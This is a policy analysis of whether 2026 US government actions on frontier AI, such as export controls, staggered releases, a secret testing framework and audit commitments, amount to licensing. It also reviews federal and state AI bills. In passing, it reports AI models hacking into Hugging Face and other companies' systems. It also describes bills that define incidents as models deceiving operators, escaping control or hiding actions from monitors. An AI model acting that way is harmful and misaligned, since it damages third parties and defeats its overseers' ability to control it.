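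OpenAI complied on 26 June. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day and called the change "bad news". To choose the first customers, OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The company described its decision as voluntary. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted the limits as the best path to a broad release within weeks, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

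OpenAI had some reasons of its own for caution. It was still testing its safeguards during the preview, and it had restricted GPT-5.5 earlier in the year. But its safety rules don't explain the change, because GPT-5.6 had not reached their critical level for hacking. Altman had also told his staff that the company did not want to release models this way in the long run.

The limited release lasted 13 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after CAISI ran more tests and the two sides held more meetings. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman described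 weeks of "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes.

The official was right about the law. But Altman had wanted to release the model on 26 June, and OpenAI released it to the public only after officials were satisfied. Transformer's report that CAISI was peripheral to the decision is consistent with the Axios account if CAISI ran the tests and more senior officials decided what to do.

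### The case that this was licensing

On the day of OpenAI's limited release, Dean Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that his prediction of a licensing regime had "proven correct". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. SmarterX reported that Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the question, though he said the views were his own.

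Ball also thought the delays could ruin developers. They earn back the cost of a new model in its first few months, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens what he called "the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He expected the government's approach to break the industry within three to six months. That forecast depended on developers remaining limited to about 100 approved customers, but within two weeks both companies were selling their models to the public again.

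The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion. It conceded that no single step amounted to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argued that the steps together gave the president control over what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It was particularly worried that an administration could give early access to its political allies and deny it to their opponents.

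*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written from a free-market perspective, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and suggested it might be worse than an FDA for AI. A regulator created by Congress would have to make technical decisions, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

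Anthropic had already released Fable when Lutnick sent the letter, so the government was recalling a product. The R Street Institute called the Fable directive the preclearance that the order had disclaimed, but that isn't quite right, because a recall power still lets developers release a model without approval and dispute the government's objections afterwards. The comparison with preclearance fits better after 12 June, when Anthropic could not bring Fable back without the department's agreement, and it fits GPT-5.6 from the start.

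### The case against

The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted a permanent approval system. They applied to one company and rested on export law, which restricts who may receive an American product, not what an American company may publish at home. The government imposed them in response to a specific report of a flaw and lifted them once Anthropic had dealt with it. In May the White House had disowned Hassett's comparison with drug approval, and in July it still insisted that developers did not need anyone's permission.

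Most of these points apply to Anthropic's case but not to OpenAI's. Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and the government asked for limits because of what the model could do. The request also covered American customers, so it went well beyond the usual purpose of export controls. Both episodes were short, which suggests that officials were not trying to keep models from the public indefinitely. But requiring approval is licensing even when the approval comes quickly, and Commerce kept the power to restrict Anthropic again.

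A wish to punish Anthropic can't explain why officials also held up OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them, though hostility may have made them less patient with Anthropic on 12 June. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in June. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the government's action on 12 June.

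Developers of models as good at hacking as Mythos faced de facto licensing between 12 June and 9 July. The term fits OpenAI best, because it had a model ready, delayed the public launch when officials asked, and went ahead when they agreed. The letter to Anthropic required an actual licence for foreign users, so "de facto" applies only to Americans, who needed no licence but lost the model anyway. Calling this a regime would go beyond the evidence, because there were only two cases in four weeks and the administration had no settled rules.

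### Whether voluntary testing caused it

The export controls would probably have happened without any voluntary testing. Congress passed the law they were based on in 2018, six years before the first testing agreements. The warning came from Amazon, not from a government test, and the NSA reportedly wanted controls before Fable was public. The White House had objected to wider access to Mythos more than a month before Trump signed the order. Government testers had examined Fable before its launch, but this didn't lead to any restriction.

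Officials accused Anthropic of refusing a request to fix or withdraw a model after release, not of refusing a test. Londoño inferred from the episode that companies which don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had submitted and still lost its models. Other developers may be reassured that the government didn't punish anybody for declining to be tested, but worried that taking the test didn't protect Anthropic.

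Voluntary testing may still have made the controls easier to use. Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own risk assessment. When members of Congress asked who had done the assessment, he pointed to CAISI. Testers who already knew the models could assess a warning quickly and judge whether a fix had worked. They may also have helped end the controls sooner, because officials without technical advice would have found it harder to decide that Fable was safe enough.

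The order could have raised officials' expectations. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic the Fable release was the order's first test case, and a senior official blamed the controls partly on the company's failure to meet expectations set before the launch. By Volokh's definition, this would be a real but modest slippery-slope effect, because a voluntary scheme would have made officials more willing to use a power they already had. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from anonymous sources defending a decision after it was made.

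The link is more direct with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials the model and its launch plans in advance, which gave them a chance to ask for limits before the public had it. OpenAI's reasons for agreeing to those limits are less certain. The Center for American Progress was sure that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, but that doesn't show it would have accepted a limited launch without Anthropic's example. A 13-day delay also did far less harm than an open-ended shutdown would have. In the invented example of a 14-day review, a 14% chance of a sanction was enough to make accepting the review worthwhile, and after 12 June OpenAI could easily have put the chance higher.

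A test might become a requirement by five routes, and the record best fits the one in which officials use another power to punish refusal, although Anthropic's refusal was not about a test. Officials also chose who got early access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but the general releases followed too soon for that to become the main form of control. Nobody made testing compulsory, and there is no sign that peer pressure, buyers, insurers or courts played a part.

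The best evidence that the export power now backed the voluntary scheme came after both models were back on sale. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. Sacks had worried about a later administration, but Kessler was an official of the one Sacks advised.

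## Do the later voluntary commitments in the United States amount to a licence?

On paper, neither of the voluntary arrangements made in August and September 2026 amounts to a licence. In early August the White House completed the testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. On 29 September six companies promised to tighten their own controls and hire outside auditors, but these promises give officials no say over releases. The August framework is harder to judge because the White House did not publish it, so it could contain conditions that only the participating companies know about.

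### The unpublished framework

The talks behind the framework reportedly covered more than testing. At the start of July, officials and developers were negotiating benchmarks and timelines for new models, as well as rules on who would get access to them in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Late that month, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

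On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August, but the White House would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. She describes the text they reviewed as a draft, which seems to conflict with the official's statement that the framework was complete. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

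Most of what is known about the terms comes from anonymous sources and the June order, which set the 30-day limit and the classified benchmark. Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), expected the access rules to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It was unclear which trusted partners would get models early, or whether they could include foreign governments. The framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding them.

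One reported term of the commitments would go beyond the order. Techdirt quotes a press report that the White House will share the models with federal agencies and trusted corporate partners. Under the order, the developer releases the model to partners it has chosen together with the government. If officials now pass the model on themselves, they have more control over who gets it. The report may just be loosely worded, since it also counts the 30 days back from public release, as many summaries of the order wrongly do. The text of the commitments would settle both points.

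### Objections from people who had not seen it

Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry feared firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. It adds that officials were not going to publish the framework but planned a public event that month to promote it.

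Staying out could also be risky for an uninvited developer. Jeffrey Kessler pointed out in July that the Commerce Department could restrict the models of companies that did not follow the order's pathway. From August, part of that pathway was secret, so officials could fault a developer for not following a procedure it had never seen. This probably affects few firms for now, because few can build a model good enough at hacking to be covered.

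Democratic senators asked the administration how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Kirsten Gillibrand led the group, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). In their letter, which Sen. Schiff's office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators asked about limits on development, release, export, customer access and continued deployment. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They accepted that the government might have to act quickly against a real danger, but argued that clear standards would help national security by preserving companies' incentives to build and use American models.

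Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was among them. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) connects the letter to the government's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, made a fuller case against it in August in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026). He accepted that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He also expected that if officials were satisfied with a model, people would suspect them of rewarding a political friend or overlooking a serious flaw, and that if officials found it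 unsafe, people would suspect them of punishing an opponent.

### Telling a request from a condition

Suppose a developer shows officials a new model, they find a weakness, and the developer fixes it before releasing the model. If the framework provides only for officials to share their findings, the developer chose to wait. But if participants must agree not to release a model until the testers confirm the fix, the developer needed their approval, a requirement it accepted by joining the framework. Outsiders would see the same events in both cases.

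The developer may not be free to explain what happened. The nondisclosure rules that Axios expected might only stop officials from leaking a company's secrets, which would be sensible. If they also bind the company, it could not tell the public that officials had asked it to wait. Much of the evidence about GPT-5.6 came from statements by Sam Altman that such rules would have barred.

If the framework is as voluntary as the administration says, secrecy hurts the administration too. The administration could answer much of the suspicion by publishing what happens when a developer declines and when a model does badly. The June order classifies the benchmark, but it neither requires officials to publish the rest of the framework nor tells them to keep it secret.

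On the public evidence, the August framework is voluntary testing. A developer may refuse, and nobody has reported a clause that lets officials block a release. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, but its best evidence is what officials did in June and July, not the framework's known terms. The framework is probably least voluntary for Anthropic, because of the promises the company made when Commerce lifted the export controls.

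### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

The argument that developers could be trusted to supervise themselves became harder to make over the summer. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed that its models had broken into other companies' systems three times. Several developers also supported calls to slow the development of frontier models.

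On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signers as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House's later statements list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it had attended the August briefing and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

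The document calls for four layers of control at each company. First, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

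The Joint Commitment covers a wider range of dangers than the June order, which deals only with hacking. But none of its four layers includes a government test or makes a release wait for an audit. It is further from a licence than CAISI's agreements are, because it doesn't give the government access to a model.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means that it isn't legally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also praised the companies' "self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for anybody to come and get into such complex models, even though the agreement was to let outside auditors do so.

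A company that broke its commitments might still lose the president's goodwill, which every developer had reason to value after June. But there is little sign that the White House meant the commitments as a step towards licensing. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and is also supposed to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

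### The deadlines of 3 December

The September document set no deadlines, but the White House announced some after the task force met the six companies on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

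Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model a week later, before the auditor had found anything. The auditor could also start work a month before the company has the minimum standards that an audit would normally check.

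The deadlines make the promises easier to check. On 1 January, outsiders will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor, which they could not usefully ask in October. Officials took about nine weeks to go from an undated pledge to a public deadline, and they needed no new law. But the White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline, and a company that misses one can still release models.

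### Why a critic of approval could accept audits

Londoño had called the government's conduct in June a licensing system in disguise, yet he largely welcomed the Joint Commitment. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) wrote about a problem the commitment does not address. He argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

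His August essay helps to explain why he could accept audits. He thought a model evaluation was useful as a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. If something goes wrong when a hospital uses a model, a sound evaluation can help the hospital work out whether the fault lay in the model or in how the hospital set it up. An evaluation can do this even if nobody has the power to stop a release.

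Private audits also avoid much of what critics of approval objected to in May. An auditor can work while the company keeps selling its models, so the audit need not cause delay. Officials cannot use the audit to favour one developer over another, and a company that thinks its auditor is biased can hire a different one. An auditor may fear blame as much as the officials Chilson and Marchand described, but it can't keep a model off the market to protect itself.

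However, a company that can easily replace its auditor can also replace one that is too strict. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to keep the work. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company monitors its model only for attacks on banks and power stations, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works while the model is breaking into a software firm.

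In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution), Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Someone who trusts lawsuits and customers to punish a careless developer may find that acceptable. The arrangement is much worse if a single bad release could do damage that no lawsuit would repair.

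### How the promises could gain legal force

The FTC can already act against companies that deceive the public. If a company falsely announced that it had an independent auditor, the agency might have a case, even though the original promise was voluntary. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but he put its chairman near the top of the task force a few days later.

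Courts could also treat the commitments as evidence of the standard of care, particularly now that six of the largest AI companies have promised to hire auditors. This would make skipping an audit more expensive, but it would not give anyone a veto over a release.

The signers left room for Congress to turn the commitments into law. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", although Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. If Congress copied the four layers into a statute, it would require controls and audits, but it would create a licence only if it also made a model's release depend on the result.

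### Releases after July

GPT-5.6 was the last model that a developer is known to have held back at officials' request. On 21 July, less than two weeks after GPT-5.6's public launch, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. Forlini mentions no request to delay or limit that release, so it looks like ordinary voluntary testing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models between August and early December. The table marks open questions about these models as "not established". A test may well have taken place, and the developer may have described it in the system card, the document that sets out a model's safety testing.

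| Model | Did the developer disclose government testing? | Did the release reportedly wait for officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | It disclosed giving the government access before release | No wait reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 series | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established |
| Google's Gemini 4 | Not established | Not established |

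These releases show that officials were not keeping all the strongest new models from the public. They don't show that developers could release them whenever they liked, because officials may have agreed quickly. The government probably had some access to Fable 5.2, given what Anthropic promised when the export controls ended. Even a confirmed test would not show whether the company had to wait for the result.

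## Which US bills and laws tied release to a test?

By December 2026, no law in the United States required a developer to pass a government test before releasing a model. The closest bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing their largest models unless they took part in a government testing programme, but a bad result would not have stopped a release.

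The main bills of 2026 relied on private auditors or on emergency powers to shut a model down. None of them made CAISI's voluntary test compulsory, which would have been the clearest sign that voluntary testing was turning into a mandate.

### The licensing framework of 2023 and California's SB 1047

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in September 2023, before the government had tested any frontier models. Their framework, a short outline for a law, would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To qualify, a company would have had to run programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework didn't specify how bad a test result would have to be for a company to lose its licence.

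Voluntary testing can't have given the two senators the idea of licensing, because the first agreements with developers were almost a year away.

California's legislature passed a different kind of bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before releasing such a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. The developer did not need an official's consent, but the state's attorney general could sue, and a judge might then have stopped the release.

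Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. He did not object to testing itself or predict that it would lead to licensing.

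### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those real attackers could be expected to use. Some of the work would be classified.

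Besides testing for hacking, the department would estimate how likely a model was to escape its operators' control, deceive them, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. The bill also lists "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, though it is hard to see how anyone could test for that before a release.

Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work). Section 4(b) forbids anyone who hasn't met these duties from deploying a covered system, and publishing an open-source model counts as deployment. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. A company earning $10 million a day from a new model, as in the invented example of a 30-day review, could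 still come out ahead if fined the minimum.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model whatever the testers found. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it had identified and would develop containment measures, but only as recommendations.

Officials might still have been able to delay a release, because the bill doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part. If the department disliked a model's results, it could keep asking for more data and argue that the developer had not yet complied and so could not deploy. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test and has no appeal procedure of its own, so the developer would have to challenge the delay in court.

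Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a plan for more permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", informed by the test results. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for controlling it, including "potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law before any of these measures took effect, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

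This bill ties testing to permission more clearly than the other federal bills, because it makes taking the test a condition of release and requires officials to plan for licences. It still falls short of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, since the department could not refuse a release because of the results. SB 1047 was stricter in that release depended on the outcome of the assessment, although the developer did the assessing.

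*Chemical Facility Security News*, a blog on industrial security regulation, also saw the bill as a step toward regulation. Its *Review* of the bill (2025) acknowledges that the department would get no power to regulate developers, but calls the arrangement a de facto regulatory scheme that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". "Certain" is too strong, since Congress could ignore the plan, but bills rarely set out the next step so openly.

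The bill gives Sacks's warning less support than it seems to. Its test is compulsory from the start, it assigns the testing to a department outside the CAISI programme, and the two senators who introduced it had already proposed licences in 2023. They would probably have written a similar bill even if CAISI had never tested a model. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after its introduction and same-day referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

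### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It would make CAISI permanent in name, but its sections on CAISI and frontier models would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by CAISI, to check its work every six months. The auditor would judge whether the company had kept its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate. If the auditor found a breach of the audit rules that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the attorney general within seven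 days. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order to make the company comply. These provisions give no official the power to veto a release.

Government testing would stay voluntary under the draft, which directs CAISI to assess models using public information, audit reports and whatever companies choose to provide. The draft would also set up a separate voluntary testing programme for general-purpose models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

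One clause in the draft addresses the fear that voluntary testing leads to licensing. If a company gave CAISI information about an activity, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity. A developer could then take a test without worrying that it was supplying evidence for a future restriction. But the clause fits awkwardly with CAISI's other duties under the draft, because CAISI would also receive the compulsory audit reports and refer violations for enforcement. The drafters would need to say more precisely which information the clause protects.

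Other parts of the draft could push towards more control. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, more than six times its 2026 budget, though much of the increase is for licensing and supervising auditors. From 2028 the director would also have to tell Congress every year about gaps in CAISI's legal powers, which would probably lead the agency to ask for some of the powers it lacks.

### The FRONTIER Act

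Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan's support. It keeps the draft's audits but moves the licensing of auditors from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also adds an emergency power to stop a model. During those seven weeks, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. That probably influenced the new provisions, because several of them deal with problems the episode exposed.

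The duties increase with the developer's size:

| Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model before or at its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a risk framework, have an outside audit every year and register with the department |
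| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

None of this includes a government test, and a developer could release a model between two audits. The report on a new model must list the developer's risk assessments and their results, but no official has to approve it.

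The bill's registration requirement looks more like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company of that size. Loesel's account of China's algorithm registry is a reason to watch such filings, but officials would need new powers to turn this requirement into a licence.

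The bill's licensed verifiers have more reason to be strict than the auditors that six companies promised to hire under the Joint Commitment. The developer chooses and pays both, but a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The Under Secretary can raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but can't lower it, a weakness Newsom might have recognised. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing than that, the law won't cover them unless Congress changes it.

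### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe has to be. It defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", which an official could read broadly.

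The secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides there is no time. If the department serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses by 15 April. At the hearing, the department has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

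To keep the model off the market, the secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding, before then. If he issues it on 14 April, it lasts until 13 July, and he can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if he makes a new finding for each renewal. The model could be unavailable for more than four months before he had to renew the order. He would have to lift the order earlier if the developer met its conditions or the danger passed.

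A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would consider whether the evidence had justified it. The secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts, but a single provisional order could have covered either the export controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, or OpenAI's limited release, which lasted 13.

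After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to handle the case quickly and could overturn the order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power to block doesn't require a government test. A provisional order needs no technical assessment, and a final order needs one only if the secretary has already published methods for the assessment. The developer also doesn't need permission in advance, which is the main difference from an FDA for AI.

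The procedure would still have been a large improvement for a developer in Anthropic's position. Lutnick would have needed to state the reason for the order and the conditions for lifting it, send it to Congress within three days, and defend it at a hearing. The bill also lets federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. They could use another law instead only if it expressly mentioned that section.

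An administration could try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick, for example, could have argued that his worry about foreign military intelligence was an ordinary export control matter, to which the limit did not apply. The clause might also do little for a company like OpenAI, which agreed to an informal request. It lets a developer sue over an unauthorised restriction, but a developer that wants good relations with officials may prefer to wait two weeks.

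### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from very expensive AI systems to be able to slow or shut down those systems and cut off users. It would not require testing.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way. The secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, so the power is one of recall and could not be used just because a new model did badly in a test.

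In another way, the text is broader than the announcement, because the incident need not be a catastrophe. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage would count. A model that hid its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal its developer and operator had not intended, would also count, even if nobody was hurt. Only events during structured testing are exempt. AI agents quite often do things nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted to act could usually find a qualifying incident. The main protection against a shutdown over something trivial is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

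The bill sets no time limit on an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if he doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It could get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order could last much longer. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

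### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the SB 1047 veto, state legislators turned to disclosure requirements. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The version the New York legislature first passed, like SB 1047, forbade the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law follows SB 53. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

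According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California, New York and Illinois measures all require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

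Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, though it doesn't license the auditors. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership and business details with a state agency. None of the three requires a developer to get the state's consent before releasing a model. A company that published an alarming risk assessment could release the model the same day, though a future plaintiff could use the assessment as evidence.

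New York announced a state testing centre in November 2026. The state's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to submit their models to government testers or wait for results, so the centre would need developers' cooperation or a new law.

Congress might prevent such a law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside assessments and incident reports. The ban expressly covers any requirement to get certification or approval as a condition of release, or to provide a model for an outside assessment. New York could still invite developers to its centre but couldn't require them to come. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois measures as the kind of state laws the clause targets.

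The June draft went further in some respects. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though only for three years. People who want states to act while Congress doesn't would oppose either version. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### What the new Congress could change

The federal bills had support from both parties but were not close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, had wanted the committee to start amending it that month. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

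In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw more willingness to regulate than before but no quick way to do it. Some AI companies had begun to propose mandatory testing.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start over. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a national standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

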